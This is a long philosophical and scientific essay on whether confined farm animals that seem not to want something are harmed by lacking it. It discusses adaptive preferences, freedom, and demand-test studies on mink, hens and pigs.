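The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences on the grounds that few people would have any wants left if they gave up those that their circumstances had shaped. People adjust their ambitions to the jobs, partners and places within reach, and he thinks many of the resulting preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. A woman who once hoped to be a concert pianist may become a piano teacher and come to love teaching. It would be strange to discount her satisfaction just because she would never have discovered it if she had played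 better. Bruckner distinguishes good cases from bad ones by whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. If the teacher does, she has reason to act on it.

Sen's housewife might also endorse her preferences on reflection, since the circumstances that shaped her wants have probably shaped her view of them too. Bruckner grants that endorsement on reflection is not always enough, because someone could reflectively endorse plainly irrational preferences. But he thinks requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding, and most of us could not meet that requirement for our own careers.

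Elizabeth Barnes makes a different objection, on behalf of disabled people who are content with their lives. Other people often suspect that they have adapted as the fox did, and that their contentment results from how little is open to them. Barnes replies that this suspicion has no force unless one already believes that disability is bad for people. Adaptation might explain why people are content with something bad, but it cannot show that the thing is bad. We do not treat gay people's gladness at being gay as a coping mechanism, even if they have faced a great deal of hostility for it, because we do not think that being gay is a misfortune.

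Likewise, anyone who calls hen B's calm a symptom of deprivation needs independent evidence that she is deprived. Nussbaum had such evidence about the malnourished women, because doctors know how malnutrition harms people, even those who do not complain of it. If a bare cage gave hens brittle bones, that would be similar evidence, but of harm from lack of exercise rather than from being unable to nest.

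Barnes is also defending people who can speak for themselves. Those who became disabled as adults can compare life with and without a disability from experience, as Mill wanted his judges to do. Critics often say that it is disrespectful to tell such people that their preferences are adaptive. Rosa Terlazzo addresses this complaint in a 2016 paper that the Diversity Reading List summarises. She tries to keep the concept for criticising injustice while respecting the people it applies to. Discounting a hen's contentment would not insult her, but it could still be a mistake.

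### Telling adaptation from lack of interest

Imagine a slave who has become indifferent to freedom. He does not claim that slavery is better. He just no longer cares, and we want to know whether he has adapted or is simply uninterested, like the man who never liked swimming. The tests that philosophers have proposed disagree about him:

| What to check | What it implies about the indifferent slave |
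|---|---|
| Has the restriction reversed any of his preferences? | No sign of adaptation, because indifference is not a reversal |
| Is he free to do otherwise? | Nothing either way, because he is not free to leave |
| Would he care again if he were free again? | If so, he has adapted |
| Does he endorse his indifference on reflection? | If so, it deserves respect |
| Is it bad for him, did he acquire it in bad conditions, and would it change in better ones? | If so on all counts, he has adapted in a way that should worry us |

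The first check is a condition that Elster tentatively proposes. When someone's options change, he may become indifferent between things he used to rank, but he should not reverse their order. When the fox turns away from the grapes, he should not also switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. Elster imagines a man who, while free, would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp he comes to prefer being a guard to being free, and being free to being a prisoner. Elster counts this reversal as irrational. If the man had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have called it "a truly Stoic mastery of self". So a slave who comes to prefer slavery fails the condition, but one who merely stops caring does not, even though he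 is the one who resembles hen B.

Elster's test of freedom to do otherwise is more useful for animals. If someone wants to do something and knows she is free to do it or not, a lack of alternatives cannot be the reason she wants it. Hen D could nest and doesn't care to, so she passes a version of this test, provided she has learned what her nest box is. Passing the test can show that a preference is not adaptive, but failing it does not show that the preference is adaptive, since the man who never liked swimming also fails while the pool is locked.

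Testing whether a preference would change back requires changing the person's situation. Elster takes up Sen's example of a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city. Suppose he moves and comes to prefer city life. If this is because he has learned something about cities, he should still prefer them after returning to the country, but if he has merely resigned himself to the city, his preference should change back. Elster admits that this test is imperfect, since some changes unrelated to learning, such as addiction, are also hard to reverse.

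If people always come to prefer the situation they are in, asking which life they prefer is pointless, because the answer depends on when we ask. Elster notes that a utilitarian who can measure satisfaction can still compare country life with country tastes to city life with city tastes. For the hens, this means comparing hen C, who has the urge and a nest, with hen B, who has neither. Symmetrical desire theorists and antifrustrationists already disagree about that comparison, and knowing how hen B came to lack the urge does not resolve their disagreement.

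### Freeing a man by ridding him of his desires

Even if the slave's indifference is genuine, most people would say that he is not free. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, once described freedom as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires, but he later saw that this had an unacceptable consequence. In a passage that Elster quotes, he wrote that on such a view "I could increase freedom as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them". On that view, a prison governor could free every inmate, still locked in, by conditioning them to stop wanting to leave.

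Berlin concluded that freedom depends on what a person could do, including things he does not want to do now but might later. On the view he gave up, only hen A is unfree to nest, because the cage thwarts only her. On his later view, hens A and B are unfree to nest, and hens C and D are free to. The unused nest box therefore adds to hen D's freedom, though perhaps not much, since Berlin thought the importance of options matters as well as their number.

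Elster thinks that Berlin's argument works against conditioning, and against the kind of adaptation that the fox undergoes, but not against someone who deliberately trains himself to want only what he can get. Epictetus, who had been a slave, is the obvious example. Elster is willing to call such a person free, because he thinks a free man is one who can do everything he autonomously wants to do. He admits he has no general test for which wants are autonomous. Berlin answered that learning to want only what one can get may make a man happier or more secure, but does not increase his political freedom; a Stoic slave's owner, for example, can still sell him.

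This answer also separates freedom from well-being. John Locke described a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he has been longing to talk to, and locked in. He wakes and gladly stays, unaware of the lock. Locke said that the man stays willingly but is not free to leave. The lock makes him less free, but it does not seem to make his evening worse. Similarly, hen B is less free than hen D, but to conclude that she is worse off, we would also have to assume that freedom is part of what makes a life go well, even for someone who never misses it.

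Many people believe that human beings need freedom to live well, even if they are content without it. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, discuss a Kurt Vonnegut story in which aliens put a human couple on display. The aliens keep them busy by letting them manage a large investment that is supposedly waiting for them on Earth, and the couple take pleasure in their successes. Most readers feel that something is wrong with the couple's lives, however much they enjoy them. Browning and Veit are not sure this shows that human well-being requires freedom. The aliens have also deceived the couple, which may explain part of the reaction. A slave who knows his position and does not mind it would be a better test, but our conviction that nobody should own him may affect how well we think his life goes, even though owning him could wrong him without making his life any worse.

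### Do animals have an interest in liberty?

The political philosopher Alasdair Cochrane denies that freedom matters for its own sake to most animals. The philosopher Lori Gruen's essay *The Ethics of Captivity*, published by the National Humanities Center, quotes his claim that most animals "cannot frame, revise and pursue their own conceptions of the good". A human being has plans for her life, so imposing a different life on her harms her even if it is comfortable. Cochrane argues that animals without such plans are not harmed in this way. They may still need freedom to find food, company or shade, and captivity often makes them suffer. But on his view, if their keepers could supply everything they need, captivity itself would not harm them.

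Gruen grants that perhaps no other animal is autonomous in Cochrane's sense, but she thinks autonomy can also mean directing one's own behaviour. Animals store food for later, save tools, deceive rivals, and choose whom to spend time with. She concludes that their liberty to make such choices is valuable in itself, and that keeping them under someone else's control is objectionable even when they are comfortable. This shows that captivity can take something away from animals. It is less clear that the loss makes them worse off, because an animal can make choices without caring how many it has.

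In *Free as a Bird?*, published by Justice Everywhere, Angie Pepper tries to close this gap by asking what people value in their own freedom. They value making their own choices, even when the results may be bad, and achieving things for themselves instead of having others deliver them. Neither requires a conception of the good life, so Pepper sees no reason to limit them to humans. She quotes Tom Regan's comparison between a captive wolf whose keeper feeds him and a wolf who hunts with his pack. Both get their food, but the hunting wolf also finds satisfaction in getting it.

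That is a good reason to think that the captive wolf is missing something, but Cochrane could accept it. If the hunting wolf is better off because he finds satisfaction in the hunt, then freedom has helped him get that satisfaction, and its value is still instrumental. Pepper also says that sentient animals in general would prefer to achieve their goals by their own efforts. This is a claim about what animals want, so it does not show that freedom would benefit an animal that lacked this preference, and the dispute about hen B concerns such animals.

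Delon (2022) says in *Wild Animal Ethics* that an argument for animal freedom need not settle whether freedom is part of an animal's good or an irreplaceable means to it. He names Valéry Giroux, who argues that animals have an interest in liberty, among the philosophers who think that control over one's own behaviour may matter for its own sake. Delon points out that people often act without reflection. We choose where to sit and when to get up without consulting a plan of life, and we would resent someone else making these decisions for us. He argues that if this control matters for us, similar control should matter for animals. Cochrane could reply that we resent the interference partly because we think of our lives as our own, which animals may not do. But a toddler who insists on climbing the stairs unaided also seems to care about control, and probably has no conception of a good life.

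Andreas Schmidt answers Cochrane without rejecting his premise. He argues that even if animals need freedom only as a means to other goods, nobody can list those goods in advance. A keeper may not know what an animal needs, and its needs may change, so giving it a range of options is better than trying to supply each good separately. An option can therefore be valuable even when the animal has shown no interest in it. A goat that ignores a patch of shade in April may need it in July. The argument does not apply to hen B, because we have stipulated that she lacks the urge and will never develop it. Farmers cannot be sure of this with their own birds, so Schmidt's argument gives them a good reason to provide options that seem unnecessary.

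### What could settle the dispute

Browning and Veit think that philosophers have relied too much on intuitions about captivity. On their view, an animal's welfare consists only of its feelings, and freedom is a matter of degree. Wild animals are less free than people imagine, since predators, rivals and the need to find food limit where they can go and what they can do. Zoo animals have less space and fewer choices, but they may be free from hunger and disease. On this view, one cannot infer that an animal is doing badly just because it is in a zoo.

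Browning and Veit distinguish two ways in which freedom might improve an animal's welfare. It might help the animal get other things, such as mates or a place to hide, in which case a zoo that supplied those things would leave the animal no worse off. Or animals might benefit from freedom itself. As evidence, Browning and Veit cite experiments in which monkeys could use a switch to change the light in their enclosure. The monkeys turned the light up when it was low and down when it was high, which suggests that they valued being able to change it more than any particular brightness. They might also have been bored and glad of something to do. If control is pleasant in itself, a zoo can provide some of it, for example with showers that elephants and tortoises can set off themselves.

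When Browning and Veit call freedom good in itself, they usually mean that having it feels good. Gruen and Pepper think it could matter apart from any feeling. A hedonist can accept that control is pleasant, but would say that the pleasure is what benefits the monkeys. Browning and Veit also consider animals that value freedom as such, but doubt that many could, since this seems to require an abstract idea of freedom and of oneself as an agent.

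Browning and Veit call for measurements of the welfare of captive and wild animals of the same species, and of captive animals before and after release. If wild animals did better than captive ones with the same resources and opportunities, that would be a reason to think freedom itself was helping them. The comparison would be very hard to make because the wild differs from a zoo in many ways at once, and Browning and Veit say that methods for it hardly exist. It would also answer only the question about feelings. Data showing that zoo wolves were as content as wild ones would count against the claim that captivity makes wolves miserable, but Gruen could accept the data and still object to the zoo.

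### Animals born in captivity

A tiger caught in the forest may pace its cage for months and then stop. If it stopped because it no longer wants to roam, it is like the fox. Elster's mechanism begins with a want that cannot be satisfied and ends when the want goes away. Most farm animals, however, have lived in captivity since birth. An animal that never wanted to roam had no frustrated want to lose, so it cannot have an adaptive preference in Elster's sense.

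But the malnourished women whom Nussbaum met had never known clean water either, and it is natural to say that they had adapted, since they would presumably have expected clean water if they had grown up with it. By that standard, an animal born in captivity can have an adaptive preference if it lacks a want that it would have developed in a place where it could act on it. The standard has to apply to particular wants, such as wanting to roam or to nest. If Browning and Veit are right that few animals have the concept of freedom, most wild animals do not want freedom as such either, so we cannot infer anything about captivity from the fact that a captive animal does not want it.

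There are at least three ways in which a hen might come to lack the urge to nest:

| Why she does not want to nest | Adaptive in Elster's sense? | Adaptive in the wider sense? |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted to, could not, and gave up | Yes | Yes |
| She grew up without a nest, and the urge never developed | No | Yes |
| Breeders removed the urge from her line | No | No |

If we offer an adult hen a nest and she ignores it, we still do not know which of these is true of her, because a hen who has given up may not try again, and one who has never seen a nest may be wary of it. To find out whether her upbringing is responsible, we would have to raise similar chicks with nests from the start.

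We have supposed that hen B never had the urge to nest. If breeders removed it, she would not want to nest however she had grown up, so her indifference is not an adaptation to her cage. Whether this clears the farmer depends on why the breeders removed the urge. If they wanted hens that would suit bare cages, the cage still explains why she lacks it, though through the breeders' plans and not through anything in her own mind. Elster doubted that rulers could deliberately shape their subjects' wants, but a breeder who removed an urge would have deliberately shaped a hen's. On the middle position, nobody involved could then use the hen's indifference to justify caging her.

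Suppose another hen lacks the urge because of a chance mutation, lives in an identical cage and feels exactly as hen B does. Her farmer may cite her indifference under the middle position, since nobody produced it to suit the cage. Yet unless the two hens would otherwise have had different lives, it is hard to believe that either is worse off than the other. Why an animal lacks a want can determine whether the lack excuses a restriction without affecting how well the animal's life is going.

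## What confined animals want and how it is measured

The argument about the chicken has one premise that no theory of well-being can settle, which is that the bird wants nothing it can't have in its cage. Hen B meets that condition because we supposed that she has no urge to nest. Biologists have to determine whether any real captive animal is like her. Over the past sixty years, they have developed several ways to measure what an animal wants and how much it wants it.

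### Choices and prices

The simplest way to measure what an animal wants is to offer it two things and see which it takes. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* (Dawkins, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers led dairy cows, twice a day after milking, to a spot 48 metres from both a pasture and an indoor barn with high-energy food. The cows chose the pasture 66% of the time, but they spent more time indoors, and the weather, season and time of day all affected where they went. Whether these cows prefer pasture therefore depends partly on whether one counts their first choices or the time they spent in each place.

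Even a clear preference shows only that an animal ranks one thing above another. A hen that always picks straw over bare wire might be desperate for straw or might barely care. Moving towards something also doesn't prove that an animal wants it, since bacteria move up chemical gradients and plants grow towards light. Dawkins puts more trust in tests where the animal must learn an arbitrary action to get something, such as pressing a lever down, and can learn the opposite action when the rules change.

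To find out how strong a want is, researchers make the animal pay. In a demand test, an animal has to work for each visit to something, for instance by pushing a weighted door, and the experimenters vary the weight. Suppose a mink can visit a pool and a room full of toys, and makes this many visits a day (the figures are invented):

| Weight of the door | Visits to the pool | Visits to the toys |
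|---|---|---|
| 0.25 kg | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 kg | 18 | 10 |
| 1 kg | 16 | 5 |
| 2 kg | 14 | 0 |

With the lightest doors, the pool and the toys look equally popular. But each time the door's weight doubles, the mink at least halves its visits to the toys and makes only two fewer visits to the pool. Economists would call its demand for the pool inelastic, like people's demand for bread. The measure of this is the slope when the logarithm of the number of visits is plotted against the logarithm of the door's weight. Over the first three weights, the slope is −1 for the toys and about −0.16 for the pool. A slope nearer to zero means that extra weight deters the mink less.

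Researchers can also compare the total weight the mink pushes in a day, which with 1 kg doors is 16 kg for the pool and 5 kg for the toys. Or they can compare the heaviest door it will push, which is 1 kg for the toys and at least 2 kg for the pool. A further measure, consumer surplus, is the area under the demand curve. It reflects how much more weight the mink would have been willing to push for its visits than it had to.

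These measures can disagree. If a mink responds to a heavy door by visiting the pool half as often and staying twice as long, its demand, counted in visits, will look elastic even though it swims as much as before. *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals* recommends the maximum price because it is not distorted when an animal changes how often it visits and how long it stays.

Researchers also need something to compare an animal's effort with, and they usually choose food. Dairy cows will push as heavy a gate to reach a rotating brush they can rub against as they will to reach food after an hour and a half without it. This shows that they want the brush, though perhaps not desperately, because a cow is not very hungry that soon after eating.

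### The mink and the swimming pool

A farmed mink lives in a wire cage about 90 cm long, with a nest box, water and a paste-like food. A wild mink patrols a territory one to four kilometres long, follows scent trails and dives for prey. Opponents of fur farming say the cage must frustrate the animal. Defenders of fur farming reply that farmed mink are healthy and breed well, and that this shows they have adapted.

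Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Catherine Clarebrough tested this in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, published in *Nature* in 2001. They housed eight male and eight female mink separately in ordinary farm cages, each with one-way doors to seven compartments. One compartment had a pool of water 20 cm deep. Another five held a second nest site made of hay, a raised platform, toys, a plastic tunnel, and novel objects such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed daily. The seventh was empty, to check whether the mink just wanted more room. Over six weeks, the researchers added weights of 0 to 1.25 kg to the doors, keeping each weight for seven days.

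The pool came first on all four measures: elasticity, consumer surplus, total effort and maximum price. According to Science News' *Consumer survey*, the mink pushed 17% more weight in total for the pool than for the hay nest, which came second.

The researchers then blocked fourteen of the mink from one thing at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50.0% when the mink had no food and by 33.8% when they could not reach the pool. It did not rise when they lost the hay nest or the empty compartment. Mason and colleagues called the responses to losing food and losing the pool indistinguishable, but the test statistic they give for the difference would normally count as significant with fourteen animals, so their manuscript may contain a misprint. Even if it does, failing to find a difference in so small a group is weak evidence that there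 is none.

The mink had worked nearly as hard for the hay nest as for the pool, yet losing the nest had no measurable effect on their cortisol, perhaps because they still had the nest box in their home cage. How hard an animal works for something is therefore not always a good guide to how much its absence will distress the animal.

Cortisol is also an imperfect sign of distress, because it helps supply the body with energy. The mink whose cortisol rose most when the pool was closed also had the largest increases in activity. That activity may have come from frustration, since the mink kept trying to reach the food and the pool when access was blocked, but not the other things.

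*To swim or not to swim* (Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) reviewed this experiment and later ones. Two fur-trade associations paid for the work, although Cooper, who had helped run the original experiment, was a co-author. The review reports mixed results from the later experiments. In one, cortisol rose after researchers blocked the pool, peaked in the second week and then fell. In another, which Mason worked on, mink scrabbled to get back in but showed no significant hormone response. The review also suggests that mink may drink less when they lose a pool, which could raise cortisol, and that blocking any familiar door might be stressful. The second suggestion fits the original experiment poorly, because blocking the doors to the hay and to the empty compartment had no such effect.

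The sixteen mink came from stock bred in captivity for more than seventy generations, and had lived on farms since birth. They still worked hard to swim, so neither breeding nor upbringing had removed the desire. But each had discovered the pool before losing access to it, so the experiment does not show that mink on ordinary farms, which have never seen a pool, want to swim.

### Urges from within and urges set off by a cue

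If a hen's urge to nest builds up inside her regardless of what she sees, keeping nest boxes out of sight will not help her, and in a bare cage she will be like hen A. If only the sight of a nest box arouses the urge, a hen who never sees one might never want one.

Barry Hughes and Ian Duncan argued that some behaviours come mainly from internal causes, so an animal has to perform them even if it has never met the things that normally prompt them. Per Jensen and Frederick Toates defined a behavioural need as a behaviour an animal should perform whatever its surroundings, even when it already has what the behaviour normally provides. If a pig with a full trough is still driven to root in the ground, rooting is a behavioural need, and more food will not meet it.

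Biologists look for several signs that an animal needs to perform a behaviour. It may make the movements without the proper materials, which they call a vacuum activity. It may do more of the behaviour than usual when it gets the chance, or show signs of chronic stress if it never does. Performing the behaviour may also be rewarding in itself. Vinke and colleagues leave open how many of these signs are enough to establish a need.

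The Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz explained the rebound after deprivation by proposing that each instinct had its own store of energy, which built up until the animal discharged it. Dawkins says that most scientists have discarded this model because it fails to explain much of what animals do. Some behaviours still fit the pattern, though. Hens prevented from dustbathing and cows prevented from lying down make up for it later.

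Swimming in mink shows few of these signs. Vinke and colleagues found no reports of mink making swimming movements on dry land, and in the one study that looked for a rebound, mink did not swim more than usual when they got their pool back.

Mason had also worried that the equipment might create the wants it was supposed to measure, since a mink at the door of a pool can see and smell the water. In *Is out of sight out of mind?*, Warburton and Mason (2003) tested six mink that could work for food, a bath, a toy or unpredictable social contact. In one condition, the mink could detect what was behind each door while choosing. In the other, the resources were farther away and screened off.

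Hiding the resources made the mink less keen on the toy, and possibly on social contact, but food ranked first whether or not the resources were hidden. All five measures except the maximum price changed or tended to change with the cues. Vinke and colleagues report the tentative conclusion that seeing the water made little difference to how much the mink wanted the bath. This is only suggestive, because the study used six animals. These mink also already knew the bath was there, so the finding may not apply to mink that have never encountered one.

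To find out whether mink miss a pool they have never known, researchers have compared farmed mink kept with and without one. Many looked for stereotypies, repetitive movements such as pacing that are common in barren cages. Most found no clear difference, though one found fewer stereotypies in mink with pools. Vinke's group measured how excited mink became when a signal told them that food was coming. Rats react more strongly to such signals when they are isolated and less strongly when their cages are enriched, so mink that missed swimming might also react more strongly. Mink without a pool did not, even after two weeks without one they had been used to.

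Vinke and colleagues conclude that swimming is probably not an innate need but "an incentive that induces its own motivation". On this view, a mink wants to swim only after it has tried swimming. They admit that some of the samples were too small to rule out a difference between the groups. Mink in both groups also paced, which suggests that something was wrong in both kinds of cage and might have hidden a smaller effect of the pool.

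Vinke and colleagues also think that mink probably use water as part of foraging. Mink use it most around feeding time, and spend much of their time there looking under the surface with their hind feet still on land. If so, a mink that has never seen a pool may have no desire to swim but still have an unfulfilled desire to explore and hunt. A pool with fish in it would be one way to satisfy that desire, and a varied cage on dry land might be another.

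Some mink seem uninterested in swimming. In one study, 14 of 40 mink with free access to water never went in. Unless fear kept them out, these mink are like hen D, who has a nest box and ignores it.

### Hens and nests

The evidence about nesting is more direct. Cooper and Appleby (2003), in *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens*, trained twelve hens to push at a locked, unweighted door into an enclosed nest box. A sensor recorded how hard and how long each hen pushed, and the lock opened after 10 newton-seconds, roughly equal to pressing with the weight of a kilogram for one second. Each hen took one test a day, at 80, 60, 40 or 20 minutes before she laid. Afterwards she had to push the door again to return to her home pen, which had food, water, litter and a perch.

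The hens worked fastest for the nest 20 minutes before laying. Forty minutes before laying, they already worked about as fast for it as they did to return to their home pen after four hours without food. Cooper and Appleby infer that hens about to lay value a nest more than they value food after four hours without it. If anything, the comparison understates the nest's value relative to food, because the home pen offered other things besides food.

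The nest box was the same in every test, but the hens worked harder to reach it as laying approached, so the extra effort probably came from something inside them. These hens had already used the nest box, so the experiment does not show what a hen would want if she had never seen one. Still, if laying brings on the urge, hiding the box will not prevent it. An ordinary laying hen in a bare cage is therefore much more likely to resemble hen A than hen B, at least in the hour before each egg, and the premise that she wants nothing her cage denies her is probably false.

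### Hens reared without litter

Dustbathing allows a clearer test of whether an animal can want what it has never had. A hen dustbathes by working loose material such as peat through her feathers, which removes stale oil. Hens in wire cages make the same movements without dust, which biologists call sham dustbathing. Because nothing in the cage prompts this behavior, it is a good example of a vacuum activity and strong evidence of an internal urge.

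Sham dustbathing apparently does not satisfy hens. *Why do hens sham dustbathe when they have litter?* describes an experiment on hens that had been without litter. Researchers let some dustbathe, some sham dustbathe and some only look at dust, then gave the birds litter. The hens that had sham dustbathed did not dustbathe any less as a result.

But those hens may have known what real litter was like, and a hen that had only ever bathed on wire might be content with wire. Anette Wichman and Linda Keeling tested this in *Hens are motivated to dustbathe in peat*, using 28 adult hens from four groups. Some had always had peat, some had had it only early in rearing, some only late, and some never. They kept peat from all the hens for a while, then measured how hard the hens would push a door to reach it. The hens were motivated to dustbathe in peat whether or not they had grown up with it.

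Hens raised without litter still want it for dustbathing, which is evidence that animals born in captivity can want what they have never known. Mink raised without swimming water may not want to swim, so biologists have to test each behaviour separately.

It is less clear whether hens suffer without a dustbath. In *Working for a dustbath*, Widowski and Duncan (2000) asked whether hens work for one to increase pleasure or to reduce suffering. They trained hens to push through a weighted door to reach peat moss, and tested them after a period without dustbathing and when they had recently had the chance to dustbathe. If going without a dustbath causes growing discomfort, hens should push much harder after the period without one.

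Of the ten hens that opened the door, six pushed more weight when deprived of dust, three pushed more when not deprived, and one pushed the same weight in both cases. Widowski and Duncan report that the hens pushed an average of 860 g when deprived and 682.5 g otherwise, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard. But deprived hens were significantly more likely to dustbathe once they got in. These results suggest that hens want dust more when deprived of it, but they don't show that its absence torments them.

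*Answer Q2E Poultry SFA 2022 008*, a summary of research on dustbathing, cites evidence that hens become more motivated to dustbathe when they see a suitable material, and also when they have more oil or parasites in their plumage. Dustbathing therefore has both external and internal causes, so the distinction between urges from within and urges set off by a cue is one of degree.

When a hen pushes on a door or hurries to a nest box, her behaviour does not show whether she is attracted to what she is trying to reach or averse to being without it. Deprivation has a weak effect, which gives some support to attraction.

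### Two standards for a good life in captivity

Rules about farm animals have often described what an animal should be able to do without mentioning whether it wants to. In 1964 the campaigner Ruth Harrison attacked factory farming in *Animal Machines*, and the British government responded by setting up a committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell. *A Decade of Progress toward Ending the Intensive Confinement of Farm Animals*, which tells this history from the campaigners' side, quotes the committee's recommendation that an animal should at least have room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs.

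The better-known Five Freedoms followed in 1979. Four concern hunger, physical discomfort, injury and disease, and stress. The other is the freedom "to perform most normal patterns of behaviour". The list uses "normal" instead of "natural" to allow for differences between farm animals and their wild ancestors.

Dawkins traces the emphasis on normal behaviour partly to the ethologist W. H. Thorpe, who advised the Brambell committee. Drawing on Lorenz, Thorpe thought that suppressing an animal's instincts could cause prolonged emotional disturbance. If an urge built up behind every natural behaviour, animals would want to perform all of them. Dawkins argues that they don't. Fleeing from a predator, scratching an itch and searching constantly for food when some nutrient is missing are all natural, but animals do these things when their lives are going badly, and a hen that never needs to flee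 is no worse off for it.

Her alternative is to ask whether animals are healthy and whether they have what they want. She keeps health as a separate question because animals do not always want what is good for them. A dog's ancestors rarely knew when they would next eat, so eating fast helped them, but the same habit can make a pet dog fat. Wild behaviour is still a useful source of hypotheses. Junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, roost in trees at night, which is a good reason to test whether chickens want to roost but does not show that they do.

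Most defenders of either standard would agree that hen A's cage is bad for her and that hen C's situation is better. They would disagree about hen B. Her cage fails the older standard because it denies her the freedom to perform a normal behaviour, but it meets Dawkins's if she is healthy and wants nothing else.

That makes Dawkins's standard better for identifying misery, since lacking a nest does not make a hen miserable if she has no urge to nest. It is less clearly a complete account of harm. Someone who agrees with Kramer and Meijboom that nesting is good for a hen will say that Dawkins has left something out, and experiments on what hens will work for cannot answer that objection. The freedom to perform normal behaviour also has a practical advantage when nobody has tested what an animal wants, because a farmer who provides for most normal behaviour will probably provide for many wants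 that no one has measured.

### Where asking the animals can mislead

*What do animals want?* (Franks, 2019) supports this kind of research but warns against treating its results as an animal's unfiltered opinion. The most basic limit is that animals can choose only among what researchers offer. If an experiment doesn't include a mate or a way out of the building, it can't show whether the animal wants either. Many researchers test only what a farm could provide within its existing housing, so the results may omit whatever the animals want most.

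What an animal wants also depends on how well it is doing. In the 1960s, researchers found that laboratory rats would work hard for opioids, but later work found that rats in large, sociable and varied housing avoided the drugs. Conversely, pigs and horses in poor condition may lose interest in sugar water, which healthy animals find rewarding. A lack of interest can therefore be a sign of poor condition, and it can be mistaken for contentment.

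Demand tests may be particularly bad at measuring how much animals value choice itself. In these tests, an animal has to learn how the doors work, decide where to go and exert itself. If an animal from a bare cage values those activities, it gets them whichever door it pushes, so its behaviour cannot show how much it values them. Animals of many species will even work for food when the same food is freely available. Work, which economists treat as something to avoid, may be part of the reward for a bored animal.

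It can also be hard to tell what an animal is choosing. Franks describes experiments in which capuchin monkeys sometimes picked food they were known to dislike, apparently to gain control or learn about their options. And an animal that prefers A to B may prefer B to both A and C once C is added.

An animal may also work for something it does not enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, which drives an animal towards a reward, from liking, which is closer to enjoying it. Mason and colleagues argue that pleasure is key to motivating choices, so what animals work for should usually indicate what matters to their welfare. This presumption is reasonable for swimming and nesting but weaker for opioids.

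### What would show that an urge is absent

It is much easier to show that an animal wants something than that it does not. A hen that forces a heavy door to reach a nest wants the nest, at least in the behavioural sense. If she stays put, she may be frightened or ill, may not know what is behind the door, or may have already laid her egg that morning.

To show that a hen lacks the urge to nest, researchers would have to test her in the hour before laying, when other hens work hardest to reach a nest. She would need to be healthy, familiar with the nest box, and able to enter it through an open door without effort. She should also be willing to work for food in the same apparatus, because her failure to work for a nest would mean little if she would not work for anything. If she ignored the box day after day, that would be good evidence that it did not attract her.

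The hen might still have an urge to nest that this box failed to satisfy. Researchers would offer other kinds of nest and watch whether she paced or made nesting movements on the bare floor before laying. They would also close the box for a time and look for signs of stress, and for a rebound afterwards. If they found none of these, the urge was probably not building up unseen.

Even then, her upbringing might be responsible, unless chicks from the same line that grew up with nests ignored them too. If a line passed all these tests, its birds would be like hen B with respect to nesting. They might still want to dustbathe, which researchers would have to test separately.

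## Animals that seem not to want: missed pleasure, boredom and apathy

Outside the laboratory, people usually judge what an animal wants by watching it. If a well-fed pig lies quietly on a bare concrete floor, a visitor may conclude that it doesn't want straw to root in. The visitor may be right, and the pig may be content. But the pig may also be missing out on a pleasure without feeling bad about it. It may be bored, or so apathetic that it takes no interest in anything. Or it may want to root but be too lame to get up.

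The pig is like hen B only if it is contented and would gain nothing from straw. A pig missing a pleasure is not miserable, but it may be worse off than it could be. If the pig is bored or lame, it probably is miserable, and the visitor has misread its stillness.

### Needs and opportunities

Whether an animal suffers when it can't do something may depend on what normally makes it do that thing. Fraser and Duncan (1998), in *'Pleasures', 'Pains' and Animal Welfare*, propose that bad feelings and good feelings evolved to solve different problems. They reason that natural selection should favour animals that act when an action's benefit to their survival and reproduction is greater than its cost, which can happen in two ways.

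An action can become worthwhile because its benefit rises, which Fraser and Duncan call a need situation. A moose, for example, gains nothing by attacking wolves until they threaten her calf, and then she may gain a great deal. An action can also become worthwhile because it carries less risk or takes less energy, which they call an opportunity situation. Suppose that play always gives a young animal 2 units of benefit by improving its coordination, and that the risk and energy involved subtract 5 units when predators are near but only 1 when the animal is safe and fed. The net value of play is then −3 in danger and +1 in safety.

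In a need situation, an animal has to keep trying until the threat is over. Thirst and fear suit this because they begin with the threat, last as long as it does and grow with its severity. A feeling like that could drive a young animal to play while a predator was watching, so it would be a poor guide to play. Fraser and Duncan suggest that animals play because they enjoy it. The pleasure comes during the activity or just after it, and no distress builds up while the animal isn't playing. Some behaviour has both kinds of motivation. Eating, for example, relieves hunger but is also pleasant for someone who isn't hungry.

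This gives a way to predict which restrictions will make animals suffer. A sow releases milk for only 10 to 20 seconds about once an hour, and a piglet that keeps missing it may starve. Being kept from the teat should therefore feel bad, and piglets kept from it scream and fight. A hen's ancestors also needed a nest at a particular time, because a hen can't hold back an egg for long without reducing its chance of hatching. Caged hens seem severely frustrated before they lay, and the demand tests support this.

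Rooting is less urgent for a pig that has eaten. Well-fed pigs spend a lot of time rooting in fresh straw and chewing it, but show no agitation when they have none. Pregnant sows on short rations, by contrast, become disturbed if they can't forage, as one would expect if hungry pigs need to look for food.

Fraser and Duncan already knew of these observations when they proposed the hypothesis, so the fit supports it only modestly. They say it still needs testing, ideally on people, who can report what they feel. Dustbathing may not fall neatly on either side of the division. Fraser and Duncan mention feather care as rarely urgent, which would make dustbathing mainly a pleasure. This fits the weak effect of deprivation that Widowski and Duncan found, but not the way hens make up for missed dustbaths later.

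### A pleasure that the animal does not miss

If Fraser and Duncan are right about the well-fed pig, keeping straw from it makes its life less pleasant without making it miserable. A hedonist who counts pleasure as a good must then say that the pig is worse off, and so must reject the premise that only misery harms.

Gloor would disagree, since the pig does not crave a change in how it feels. The disagreement is about the value of pleasure, so observing pigs will not settle it.

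The pig still differs from hen B because it would enjoy straw as soon as someone provided it, whereas she would ignore a nest box. The visitor looked for signs that the lack of straw upset the pig, but when pleasure drives a behaviour, one has to provide the thing and see what the animal does with it.

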